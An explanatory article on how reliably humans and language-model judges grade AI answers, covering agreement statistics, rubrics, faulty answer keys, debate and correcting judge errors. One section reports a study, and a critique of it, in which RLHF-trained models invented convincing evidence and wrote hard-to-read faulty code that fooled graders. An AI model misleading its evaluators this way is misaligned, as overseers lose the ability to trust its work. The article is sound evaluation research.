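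Screening out unusual graders helps more in some studies than in others. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench's grades. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. In a small team, one person can affect agreement much more. Baumartz and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about conclusions on the nudging question to a single rater, and the third clinician in the study of patients' questions had a similar effect. A practice session should show who applies a different threshold, if someone compares the graders' answers before the main work begins.

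Some disagreements between graders are about values, and practice won't remove them. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental-health experts rated AI responses, and their ratings had poor reliability on every factor. Their disagreements were systematic and reflected different clinical approaches. Researchers could train such experts to give the same answer, but only by deciding in advance which approach is right. MacGyver's graders face a milder version of this problem when they decide how much danger is reasonable.

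### An example rubric

The rubric below is an untested illustration for the following problem. Two brass keys on a steel ring have fallen behind a built-in wardrobe, to the bottom of a gap 3 cm wide and 80 cm deep. The user has a strong magnet 2 cm across, 1.5 metres of string, a wire coat hanger that is about a metre long when straightened, a 30 cm wooden ruler and sticky tape.

| | Question | Options |
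|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before reading the answer: can someone get the keys out safely with only these tools? Write down the easiest way you can think of, or the obstacle. | Yes / No / Can't tell |
| 2 | Is the answer right about whether the problem is solvable? | Yes / No |
| 3 | If it proposes a plan: can someone carry out every necessary step? If not, name the first that fails. | Yes / No |
| 4 | Would the steps, in this order, get the keys out? | Yes / No |
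| 5 | Only if 3 or 4 is "no": would changing one step fix the plan? | Yes / No |
| 6 | Only if 3 and 4 are "yes": does the plan take clearly more work than your own or the best one listed? | Yes / No / Can't tell |
| 7 | Are the reasons given true, and do they support the answer? | Yes / No / None given |

The form would list lowering the magnet on the string as the best known solution. It would also include two borderline examples: taping the magnet to the ruler, which fails because the ruler is too short, and taping it to the straightened hanger, which works.

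The problem gives measurements and materials because missing information increased disagreement among HealthBench's physicians. Graders would settle question 1 by majority vote before moving on, because MacGyver's graders agreed least about solvability. Questions 3 and 4 don't mention the magnet, so a solution that uses an unexpected method can pass, although graders will probably agree less than they would on a list of required tools. Question 4 covers interactions between steps, and question 5 records some of the severity that a plain "no" leaves out.

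Graders answer question 6 only after the plan has passed, and they have a good solution to compare it with, which MacGyver's graders lacked. Question 7 applies to working plans as well as to claims that a problem is unsolvable, which MacGyver's checking form doesn't allow. Either question should be dropped if nearly everyone in a pilot gives the same response to it, as the coherence question was in the physics study.

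Here are two answers to grade:

- **Answer A**: Tie the magnet to the string and lower it until it sticks to the keys. This works because brass is magnetic. Then pull them up.
- **Answer B**: Wrap tape around the end of the ruler with the sticky side out, push it down onto the keys and lift them. Tape can hold them because they are light.

| Question | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Right about solvability? | Yes | Yes |
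| 3. Every necessary step possible? | Yes | No, the ruler can't reach the keys |
| 4. Gets the keys out? | Yes | No |
| 5. Fixable with one change? | Not asked | Yes, use the straightened hanger |
| 6. Clearly more work? | No | Not asked |
| 7. Reasons true and relevant? | No, brass isn't magnetic | Yes |

Answer A works because the magnet grips the steel ring. Its plan is feasible and efficient, but the reason it gives is false, and a user who believed it would wrongly expect a magnet to pick up a loose brass key. Answer B gives a true reason for using tape, but its ruler is 50 cm too short.

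Graders could still disagree about question 5, since it's unclear whether tape would hold two keys and a ring. Researchers should also avoid adding up the results. With one point for each "yes" on questions 2, 3, 4 and 7, Answer A would beat Answer B by only three points to two, even though only Answer A would get the keys back.

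## When do human graders agree and still get it wrong?

Graders agree and still get it wrong when they all make the same mistake. For example, three graders might all accept a plan to stick a candle to a wall with melted wax, even though the wall is too smooth for the wax to hold. Kappa and similar statistics would not reveal the error, because they measure only reliability (how consistently graders judge the same answer) and not validity (whether their judgment is true). These statistics can also be misleading about reliability.

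### When errors are rare

Suppose two graders check 100 answers for errors:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B flags |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader A passes** | 90 | 4 |
| **Grader A flags** | 4 | 2 |

The two graders agree on 92 of the 100 answers, but each passes 94% of them, so they would agree on 0.94² + 0.06², or 88.7%, by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. If they still agreed on 92 answers but each flagged half the answers, kappa would be 0.84.

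This effect is called the kappa paradox. In an extreme case from *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters gave the same score to 13 of 14 models, but kappa was 0. This happens when one rater gives every item the same score, because the agreement expected by chance then equals the raw agreement.

Gwet's AC1 is a common alternative to kappa and has a lower chance level when one label dominates. With two labels, the chance level is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of answers that the graders flag. In the example, this is 0.113, so AC1 is about 0.91. Kappa and AC1 can differ almost as much on real data. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to a question about completeness in 11.8% of cases, and their answers had a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846.

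Researchers often treat AC1 as the fairer figure in such cases, and it is fairer for measuring how often graders agree. When the purpose of grading is to find errors, however, the low kappa is the better guide. The two graders in the example flagged ten answers between them and agreed on only two, so replacing one grader with the other would change most of the flags. Researchers can avoid choosing between AC1 and kappa by publishing the table of counts, which lets readers calculate either one.

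In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, James (2026) also recommends reporting confidence intervals. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies. Their kappa for one quality was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64, so the true agreement could be anywhere from almost none to "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale.

### Ordered scores and missing grades

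Plain kappa treats all disagreements as equally bad, which makes little sense for ordered scores. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts in proportion to the distance between the two scores under linear weights, and to the square of that distance under quadratic weights.

Suppose two graders sort 100 plans into "infeasible", "inefficient" and "efficient". Each uses the labels 40, 20 and 40 times, and they disagree on 20 plans:

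| Where they disagree | Plain kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring labels only, half at each boundary | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Only between "infeasible" and "efficient" | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Weighted kappa shows that the second pair of graders has a much more serious problem. However, these weights count every step between labels equally. For someone who needs the candle to stay up, the step from infeasible to inefficient matters much more than the step from inefficient to efficient.

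Weighting kappa doesn't solve the problem of rare labels either. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of −0.11 for two annotators who rated the form of legal summaries. They gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but nearly all their scores had the same value.

Krippendorff's alpha works with more than two graders, with missing grades, and when graders in a large pool each see different answers. Researchers choose how to measure the distance between labels, so alpha suits both ordered and unordered labels. With two graders and no missing grades, it is usually very close to kappa. For the 100 answers above, alpha is also 0.29, so switching to it doesn't help when errors are rare.

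### What more graders buy

If a single grade is unreliable, researchers can average several. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average:

reliability of the mean = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one grader and k is the number of graders. If r is 0.38, the mean of three graders has a reliability of 1.14 / 1.76, or about 0.65. Ten graders would reach 0.86 and 15 would reach 0.90, so the first few extra graders each add much more reliability than later ones.

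The formula follows from dividing the variation in grades into two parts. In this example, 38% of the variation is shared by all graders and 62% is specific to each grader. Averaging three independent grades cuts the grader-specific part to a third, or about 0.21, so the shared part makes up 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.21), or about 0.65, of the variation in the average.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AUV-BENCH*, had professional designers score 1,395 web pages from 1 to 5 on eight aspects, such as colour and layout. Three designers from a pool rated each page. Reliability ranged from 0.33 to 0.43 for a single rating and from 0.60 to 0.69 for the average of three. These figures match the formula but don't test it, because the same formula relates the two statistics Deng and colleagues used.

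The low starting point is more informative, because all the designers had at least three years of experience and had studied an example page for every score on every aspect. Deng and colleagues had also removed seven people who gave only 1s or only 5s. Even experienced graders with good examples may therefore need other graders alongside them.

But averaging can't remove an error that all graders share, because that error belongs to the common part. Suppose the common 38% consists of 30 points that reflect the quality of the answers and 8 that reflect a liking for long answers, whatever their quality. Average grades from 100 graders would have a reliability of 0.98, but only 78% of their variation would reflect quality. Adding more graders could not raise that share above 79%.

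### Votes, adjudication and recorded disagreement

Researchers usually combine labels such as "feasible" by majority vote. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). But voting makes errors more likely on answers that fool most people. If a persuasive but wrong answer has a 60% chance of fooling each grader, a majority of three will accept it 65% of the time and a majority of 15 will accept it 79% of the time. MacGyver's rule of taking the harshest label offers some protection against this, but it also produces more false alarms.

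Another option is adjudication, in which another person, ideally a more expert one, settles the disputed cases. This works well when graders disagree, but the adjudicator usually doesn't review unanimous verdicts, which is where the graders' shared errors are. Having the adjudicator also read a random sample of unanimous verdicts would take little extra work and give an estimate of how many are wrong.

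Adjudicators can be biased towards one side, so it is a good idea to hide who proposed each label, as Yeadon and colleagues did. In *Wrong but Useful* (2026), two readers independently checked existing labels, and a label changed only if both supported the change. This rule prevents one mistaken reader from altering the results, but it favours the original label when the readers disagree. The paper therefore also recalculates its results as if every objection were right, including those raised by only one reader. A conclusion that holds under both calculations doesn't depend much on the disputed labels.

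Sometimes it is better to keep graders' disagreements. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts each made 1,050 judgments of how empathetic conversations were. They mostly agreed, but the study describes their remaining disagreements as reasonable and argues against treating expert labels as the truth. It uses the experts' median judgment as a reference and compares how closely other graders agree with that median to how closely the experts agree with one another.

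How to handle disagreement between graders on open-ended problems depends on what they disagree about. Two people can reasonably differ on how much danger is acceptable, and a single gold label would hide that difference. Whether wax will hold a particular candle is a factual question, so a split vote is a good reason to test it.

### When the graders don't know enough

Graders who lack the same knowledge tend to miss the same faults, so they can agree and still be wrong. Asking people whether they are experts isn't enough to find experts. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't. Local students of English reached 80.8%, even though English was their second language and the crowdworkers' first.

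According to the study, the recruitment website's description of expertise may have been unclear. The students may also have been more attentive, so the gap doesn't measure how much linguistic training helps. Still, it shows that a short test with known answers is a safer way to choose graders than a question about their background.

Graders who work near their specialty, but not in it, may all adopt the same error after reading the same explanation from a model. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers reviewed cases where a model judge had disagreed with them about an answer's relevance. They could keep their own verdict, switch to the model's after reading its explanation, or accept the model's as subjective but viable. Near-experts and people working within their specialty kept their own verdict about equally often, in 15% to 17% of cases. But the near-experts switched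 significantly more often, while the deeper experts usually called the difference subjective. Switching wasn't always a mistake, since the model may sometimes have been right.

### Confident wording

In 2023, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether people overlook errors in confident answers. They had models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to be assertive, cautious, simple or complex, and some answers had no such instruction. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained various kinds of errors. Hosking and colleagues then carefully checked about 300 of the answers themselves. These are the shares with factual errors, excluding answers in which the model refused the request:

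| Requested style | According to crowdworkers | According to Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most factual errors of the three groups, but the crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in them. They reported about one error for every 11 the researchers found in assertive answers, and more than one for every two in cautious answers.

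Hosking and colleagues' figures are rough because they divided 300 answers among five styles, leaving about 60 for each, so each percentage represents perhaps 6 to 14 errors. They also acknowledge that their own ratings weren't strictly unbiased. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is still too large to dismiss.

A lack of time explains the crowdworkers' mistakes better than inattention does. Hosking and colleagues told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google but paid them 60 pence for a pair of answers. At the study's median rate of more than £13 an hour, that is less than three minutes to look for several kinds of errors in both. When the researchers slipped in answers to the wrong prompt in an earlier part of the study, the crowdworkers rated them lower more than 97% of the time, which suggests they were paying attention. They also marked these answers as less factual, although the facts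 in them hadn't changed, which looks like a halo effect.

### Models trained on approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people are likely to approve of. If people approve of convincing mistakes, RLHF could teach models to make them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small models on two tasks.

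In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. They graded outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before | After | Judgments that were wrong, before | After |
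|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitating people's ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, imitating general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Graders approved the trained models' outputs more often, although the outputs were barely more accurate. In the first reading experiment, graders were right about the trained model's outputs less than half the time. They tried at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes in the reading task and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

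The trained models invented more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the graders wrote. The time limit made it much easier to mislead graders. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people well over ten minutes to read, so graders had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

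The study's explanation for these results now looks doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages very short during training. For 86% to 88% of the reading examples, the model didn't have enough text to determine the answer. The program that assigned the reward didn't receive the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

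Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for one of the two reading experiments and also switched to a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer showed the earlier sign of learning to exploit the reward. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two experiments, although they found that the programming prompts had also been cut.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it doesn't change how the graders behaved, which matters more for grading. They accepted many more wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound right without being able to answer correctly, and their errors went in the same direction.

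### Length, references and fatigue

Hosking and colleagues found that people preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators valued dense answers with many references, even if these were irrelevant or lacked credibility. The preference for longer answers is especially unhelpful for household plans, since longer plans are riskier.

The same study found that when evaluators all gave the same score, they sometimes gave different reasons for it. One person may have checked the content while another was impressed by the references, and agreement statistics would not show that difference.

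Baumartz and colleagues list fatigue and rater drift, a gradual change in a grader's standards, among the reasons human grading is unreliable, especially with detailed rubrics and many responses. They don't measure how much harm fatigue does, and neither do the other studies here.

Fatigue causes shared error if everyone grades the answers in the same order, because all the graders are tired when they reach the last ones. Giving each grader a different random order makes much of this error individual, so averaging the grades reduces it. Researchers can also show each grader a few of the early answers again at the end. If the grades have changed, the grader's standards have probably drifted.

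### Faulty answer keys

Graders who use the same answer key will agree even when the key is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found faulty reference answers to 16 of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They kept 79 of the questions and corrected the answers to 14 of those. A model that answered all 79 correctly would have scored about 82% with the original key, while one that had memorised that key would have scored 100%.

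Some answer keys are correct but too narrow. One question used Basquin's law, which relates the load on a material to how many times it can bear that load before failing. The solver has to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The key used 10 million, but Yeadon and colleagues point out that 1 million is an equally standard choice. Graders using this key would all reject an answer based on 1 million.

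The problem also affects chemistry and biology, where the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the exam's answers were likely wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which cites that estimate, provides a checked and revised version of the exam and keeps disputed questions in a separate set. Separating them is better than forcing a verdict, since experts may need more time or information to settle them.

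Checking every answer key takes a lot of work, but researchers can start with the questions that models most often get wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed the multiple-choice questions on which at most one model's answer matched the key. Of the 25 questions it flagged in a high-school exam, two had the wrong key. Most of the other questions it flagged were just difficult. This method misses any wrong key that matches the models' answers, perhaps because their training data contained the same mistake.

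### Do aids for graders help?

One proposed aid is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that each model will challenge the other's errors, including false arguments made confidently. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after talking to a single model that argued for one side. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better.

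In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single model argued for one statement and answered questions, and accuracy stayed about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

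The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started about ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. With roughly 100 people in each group, the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. Even after a debate, people were wrong more than 40% of the time on a question with two options.

Carro and colleagues also tested ways of combining people's judgments. Majority votes were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, while votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Most of the improvement came from the debate, because individuals in the same pool were already right 61.3% of the time after it, and taking a majority vote added only about one point.

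Discussion didn't make the judges more accurate. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Discussion can make people agree without making them more accurate, so researchers should be cautious about the very high agreement that annotators of science and logic solutions reached after reading one another's reasons. Researchers should also keep the grades people gave before discussion.

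Graders' confidence was a more useful signal. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgments made with at least 85% confidence, accuracy rose to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the judgments remained. A researcher could accept confident grades and send the rest to an expert, but this could fail on persuasive answers. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, training the model made graders fully confident in more of the wrong answers.

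## How far can language models take over the grading?

Language models can already do much of the grading when they have a clear standard to check each answer against. People still need to grade a random sample, because the models' mistakes tend to go in one direction and vary from task to task. On household problems like those in MacGyver, one group of models that discussed the answers with each other did about as well as a single student grader, but the test covered only 50 answers.

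### How a model judge works

A model judge's prompt contains the problem, the answer and a question such as "Is this solution feasible?", usually with a definition of the label. Researchers may add a rubric, a reference solution or some graded examples. The model writes a short reason and a label in a fixed format, and a program collects the labels.

A language model judging the plan to flatten dough with a full wine bottle might write that the bottle is round, smooth and heavy enough, and then answer "yes". Like a human grader, it only reads the plan, but it can grade the same plan 16 times without getting tired, and researchers can average the results or take a majority vote.

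### Fifty MacGyver answers

Tan and colleagues compared several judges with the five students who had graded 50 MacGyver answers for feasibility, safety and effectiveness. The standard was the students' majority verdict on each criterion for each answer, or 150 verdicts in all. The last row of the table uses these verdicts to calculate the result for someone who calls every answer feasible, safe and ineffective without reading it.

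| Grader | Verdicts that match the majority |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single prompt | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason first | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o agents using ChatEval, an earlier discussion method | 76.7% |
| Three GPT-4o agents, new discussion method | 84.7% |
| Three GPT-4o-mini agents, new discussion method | 55.3% |
| Individual students | 80.0% to 84.7% |
| Same three verdicts every time | 73.3% |

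A single GPT-4o prompt did worse than the person who reads nothing. The new discussion method did much better. It works like this:

1. One agent studies the problem, another the solution and a third the criterion. Each writes down its points, and a program stores them.
2. The agents comment and question one another. Each sees only the stored points most relevant to its role, not the whole discussion, which cuts the amount of text by 63% compared with ChatEval.
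3. Each agent rates its confidence from 0 to 1. If the average is high enough, the discussion stops. Otherwise there is one more round.
4. The most confident agent gives the verdict.

The method needs a capable model, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored only 55.3% with it.

The comparison slightly favors the students over the judge, because each student's own vote helped form the majority. If all five students had tossed coins, each would have matched the majority 69% of the time, while an outsider tossing a coin would have matched it 50%. But Tan and colleagues tried seven confidence thresholds and kept the best one. If they did this on the same 50 answers, the 84.7% is slightly too high. Sampling error is about six points either way, so the judge could be somewhat better or worse than a typical student.

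A bigger problem is that these students often disagreed with one another, so their majority verdict is an unreliable standard. A judge that matches it may still be wrong about the physical world.

The prompts also tell the agents to fill in missing details with reasonable assumptions, such as the likely height of a ladder, and to present them to one another as established or highly probable. If one agent assumes that a candle is very thin, the others may accept that thumbtacks can hold it. An unfavorable assumption could instead lead them to reject an unusual plan that would work, a risk that Tan and colleagues acknowledge. That would be a serious fault in a test of creativity, where researchers hope to find such plans, and the overall 84.7% can't rule it out.

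### Marks for students' maths

Giving the right number of marks is harder than answering yes or no. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 solutions by high school students to 14 exam problems, with marks from experts. A second person re-marked 50 of the solutions and gave exactly the same mark to 82.0% of them. The other nine marks differed by one point.

Four model judges received each problem, a reference solution with marks for each step, and the student's solution. They also marked 224 solutions to the same problems written by language models posing as students. Human experts had marked these solutions in the same way.

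| Judge | Same mark, students' solutions | Same mark, models' solutions | Off by 2 or more, students' | Off by 2 or more, models' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

No judge came close to the second human marker on the students' work. Every judge did better on the models' solutions, which matter more for grading language models, but Gemini 3 Pro was still off by at least two points on about one in eight of them.

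Mao and colleagues argue that students' mistakes are more varied than models' and harder for language models to predict. Transcription may also explain part of the gap. The students wrote by hand, and the judges read computer transcriptions that the researchers had corrected and filtered. Any remaining transcription errors would affect only the students' solutions. Untidy presentation is probably not the main cause, because when the researchers had 72 inaccurately marked solutions rewritten in a standard style, 88.9% of the new marks were still off by at least two points.

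The researchers also examined 64 solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro and the experts differed by two points or more:

- In 26 cases, they disagreed about how serious an error was. The judge often gave partial credit for work that followed a mistake, where the rubric allowed none.
- In 20 cases, the issue was logical rigour. The judge tended to forgive gaps such as a missing condition.
- In 18 cases, skipped steps or an unusual layout confused the judge.

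Telling the judge to verify the solution before marking it made the marks less accurate. The share of Gemini's marks that were off by at least two points rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. Even with two graded examples from the same problem, Gemini and Qwen gave the expert's exact mark less than 40% of the time.

### Planted errors in proofs

Petrov and colleagues' judges gave far too many points to olympiad proofs in 2025, and Luong and colleagues' automatic grader ranked models well but misjudged individual proofs. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* provides a more recent test, Trojan-Bench. It contains 48 proofs based on correct solutions to the six USAMO problems from 2025. Most have planted errors for which they should lose a chosen number of points, and a few have no errors.

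Two experts scored each proof out of seven and reached a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.76. Their scores were identical for 58% of the proofs and within one point for 85%. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, the best model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached a kappa of 0.64 in a single run and 0.69 when the researchers averaged 16 runs. Without the solution and scheme, no model scored above 0.53.

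The gap between 0.69 and 0.76 could be partly luck, since there were only 48 proofs. But 0.69 is the best result from a large group of models, and picking the best one after seeing the results makes model judges look better than they are. Gemini 3 Pro reached only 0.45 in a single run. GPT-4o reached 0.06 and gave 3.1 points too many on average.

Planted errors are probably hard to spot because the rest of the proof closely resembles the reference solution, so a judge that looks for familiar steps will find most of those steps. Some smaller models graded worse with the marking scheme. Qwen3-8B had a kappa of 0.07 with the scheme and reference solution and 0.26 without them. The paper's explanation is that the scheme leads small models to award most of the points on each line.

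The paper also tests a way to make judges consider lower scores. The model writes a defence of each possible score from 0 to 7. It then rates how fair these defences are over a series of rounds, returning more often to the scores that look most promising or that it has checked least. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's only from 0.64 to 0.66. The method needs a reference solution, so it wouldn't work for new research problems.

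### Thirteen wrong answers that five models accepted

All the judges on a panel can also agree on a wrong mark. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 mark 1,151 answers that an old model, GPT-3.5, had written to school and textbook questions. All five judges gave full marks to 13 answers whose human mark, decided by a majority of three people, was zero.

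All 13 were numerical questions worth one mark. The answers had sensible units and a plausible layout but the wrong number, often because of a missed unit conversion or a factor-of-ten error. Averaging the five judges' marks can't fix such grading errors, and a researcher who reviewed only the answers on which the judges disagreed would miss them.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because the people had the reference answers and the models did not. For example, one problem was to find the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5 gave about 4.2 million newtons, which is the force from the water alone. The reference answer, 28 million newtons, also includes the force from the air pressing down on the water. A physicist without the answer key might well have accepted the smaller figure.

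With the reference answers, the judges made 2 of these unanimous errors instead of 13. But the number of answers that all five judges failed and people gave full marks rose from 9 to 12. Even without a reference, the judges had rejected 9.361 yards where the official answer was 9.4. A reference answer doesn't specify how far a correct answer may differ from it.

Yeadon and colleagues also tested longer exam questions, plots and essays. This table shows how closely the individual models' ranking of the answers matched the human one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship:

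| What the models marked | Without a reference or guidance | With it |
|---|---|---|
| School and textbook questions | 0.72 to 0.85 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| University exam questions | 0.61 to 0.69 | Not tested |
| Scientific plots | 0.84 to 0.91 | Not tested |
| Sets of five short essays | −0.01 to 0.15 | −0.10 to 0.05 |

The essay results are of little use for judging the models, because the human markers barely agreed with one another either. The average correlation between two markers was 0.05, so there was hardly any shared human ranking for a model to match.

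Graded examples reduced the average error of the five models' combined essay mark from 13.4 points out of 100 to 3.2, which is less than the typical difference of 6.8 between two people. Yet the correlation with the human ranking was still only 0.03. The models had learned roughly what mark an essay usually gets, but not which essays were better. A test of a model judge should therefore measure both its average error and whether it can tell good answers from bad ones.

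### Where judges can be trusted

Model judges do best when they can check something specific, such as a number or the labels on a plot, and worse when they have to decide how serious a gap is or whether an argument holds together. People also agree most on the specific criteria. A good reference solution usually helps, but earlier tests of model checkers found that models tend to follow a false one too.

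MacGyver's grades fall somewhere in between. Checking whether a plan uses an unlisted tool should be easy for a judge. Deciding whether wax will hold a candle is harder, and a reference solution that uses thumbtacks doesn't help much. Judging efficiency is harder still, because the judge has to think of a better plan.

Answers that are right for the wrong reason may be especially difficult for models to grade. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models write answers to fit various descriptions and then judge whether their own answers fitted. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.58 for correct answers with a bad justification and 0.79 for wrong answers with a bad justification. On the first kind, GPT-4o scored 1.00 and the newer GPT-5 scored −0.05. A low score could mean that the model wrote the wrong kind of answer or that it misjudged a suitable one, so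 this is only indirect evidence about grading.

A high score doesn't prove that a model judges well. On medical questions, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more consistent models were more likely to repeat mistakes that doctors had identified. If a model has the same misconception as the author of the solution it is grading, it will consistently approve the resulting mistake.

The newest judge in these studies, DeepSeek-V4, dates from April 2026. The leading models have improved considerably since then, so they should now be much better at catching wrong numbers and invalid steps. GPT-5.4's scores for the 2026 USAMO proofs were very close to the final scores, though the human reviewers hadn't graded independently.

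Better reasoning won't solve everything, though. A model can't work out a candle's thickness if the problem doesn't give it, or how many marks a particular school deducts for a missing condition. A generally stronger model also isn't necessarily a better grader. GPT-5.2 marked the students' solutions less accurately than Qwen 3.5 Plus did.

### Correcting the judge's totals

A judge with known errors can still be useful if people measure those errors. Suppose a model judge labels 1,000 MacGyver-style answers. People then grade a random 100 answers from each of the judge's three groups, without seeing the judge's labels:

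| Judge's label | Answers | People say efficient | People say inefficient | People say infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 400 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Inefficient | 300 | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Infeasible | 300 | 5% | 5% | 90% |

To estimate how many answers people would call efficient, multiply each group's size by its share and add the results:

400 × 0.50 + 300 × 0.10 + 300 × 0.05 = 245

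The judge rated 40% of the answers as efficient. The corrected figures are 24.5% efficient, 34.5% inefficient and 41.0% infeasible.

The corrected figure for efficient answers has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. If people had graded 300 random answers without the judge, the margin would have been about 4.9 points. The judge saves little work here because it is bad at recognising efficiency. It is better at recognising feasibility. With its help, 300 human grades estimate the total share of feasible answers (59%) as precisely as about 500 would without it.

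Researchers who compare models should estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model. Suppose the judge passes 300 of 500 answers from each of two models, but people confirm 90% of the passes for the first model and only 70% for the second. A single pooled error rate of 20% would make the two models look equally good. Researchers should also estimate the error rates on the same dataset they are grading. Gemini 3 Pro's results on models' maths solutions, for example, would have been a very poor guide to its accuracy on students' solutions.

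The correction fixes totals but not individual grades. That is enough for a benchmark, but a student who got the wrong mark would keep it. The correction also brings the totals closer to those human graders would have given, so any mistakes the graders share will remain.

Experts' time is therefore probably best spent grading the random sample carefully and then reviewing answers where a mistake would be serious. On MacGyver, these would include dangerous plans, unusual plans that the judge rejected, and claims that a problem is unsolvable. Answers chosen for this review should not be added to the random sample, because they would distort the error rates.

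### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

Sometimes researchers want to use a judge's labels directly, without correcting them. Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed the alternative annotator test for this decision in 2025. It asks whether the judge agrees with a group of graders about as well as one of its own members does:

1. Have at least three people grade the same set of answers, and have the judge grade them too.
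2. Leave out one person. For each answer, compare how well that person and the judge match the labels of the others.
3. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. The judge wins if its share is not lower than the person's by more than a chosen margin, and a statistical test supports this. The margin allows for the judge being cheaper.
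5. Repeat this for each person. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

This avoids the problem in the MacGyver comparison, where students were compared with a majority that included their own votes.

Suppose three people grade 100 answers, and in the first comparison the judge and the person tie on 70 answers, the judge does better on 12, and the person does better on 18. Counting ties for both, the judge gets 82% and the person gets 88%. The gap of 6 points is within a margin of 10 points, but the judge doesn't win, because with 100 answers the true gap could easily be larger than 10 points. It would take about 500 answers with the same pattern to show that the gap is smaller than that. With a margin of 20 points, 100 answers would be enough. Researchers should therefore choose the margin before they see the results.

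The test is also too easy to pass when people disagree a lot or one label is very common. In the MacGyver comparison, the majority called 90% of answers safe, and the students often disagreed about the rest. A judge that called every answer safe could match the other students better than a real student does, and pass the test without flagging any dangerous plans. Researchers can guard against this by running the test separately for each criterion and adding some plans known to be dangerous.
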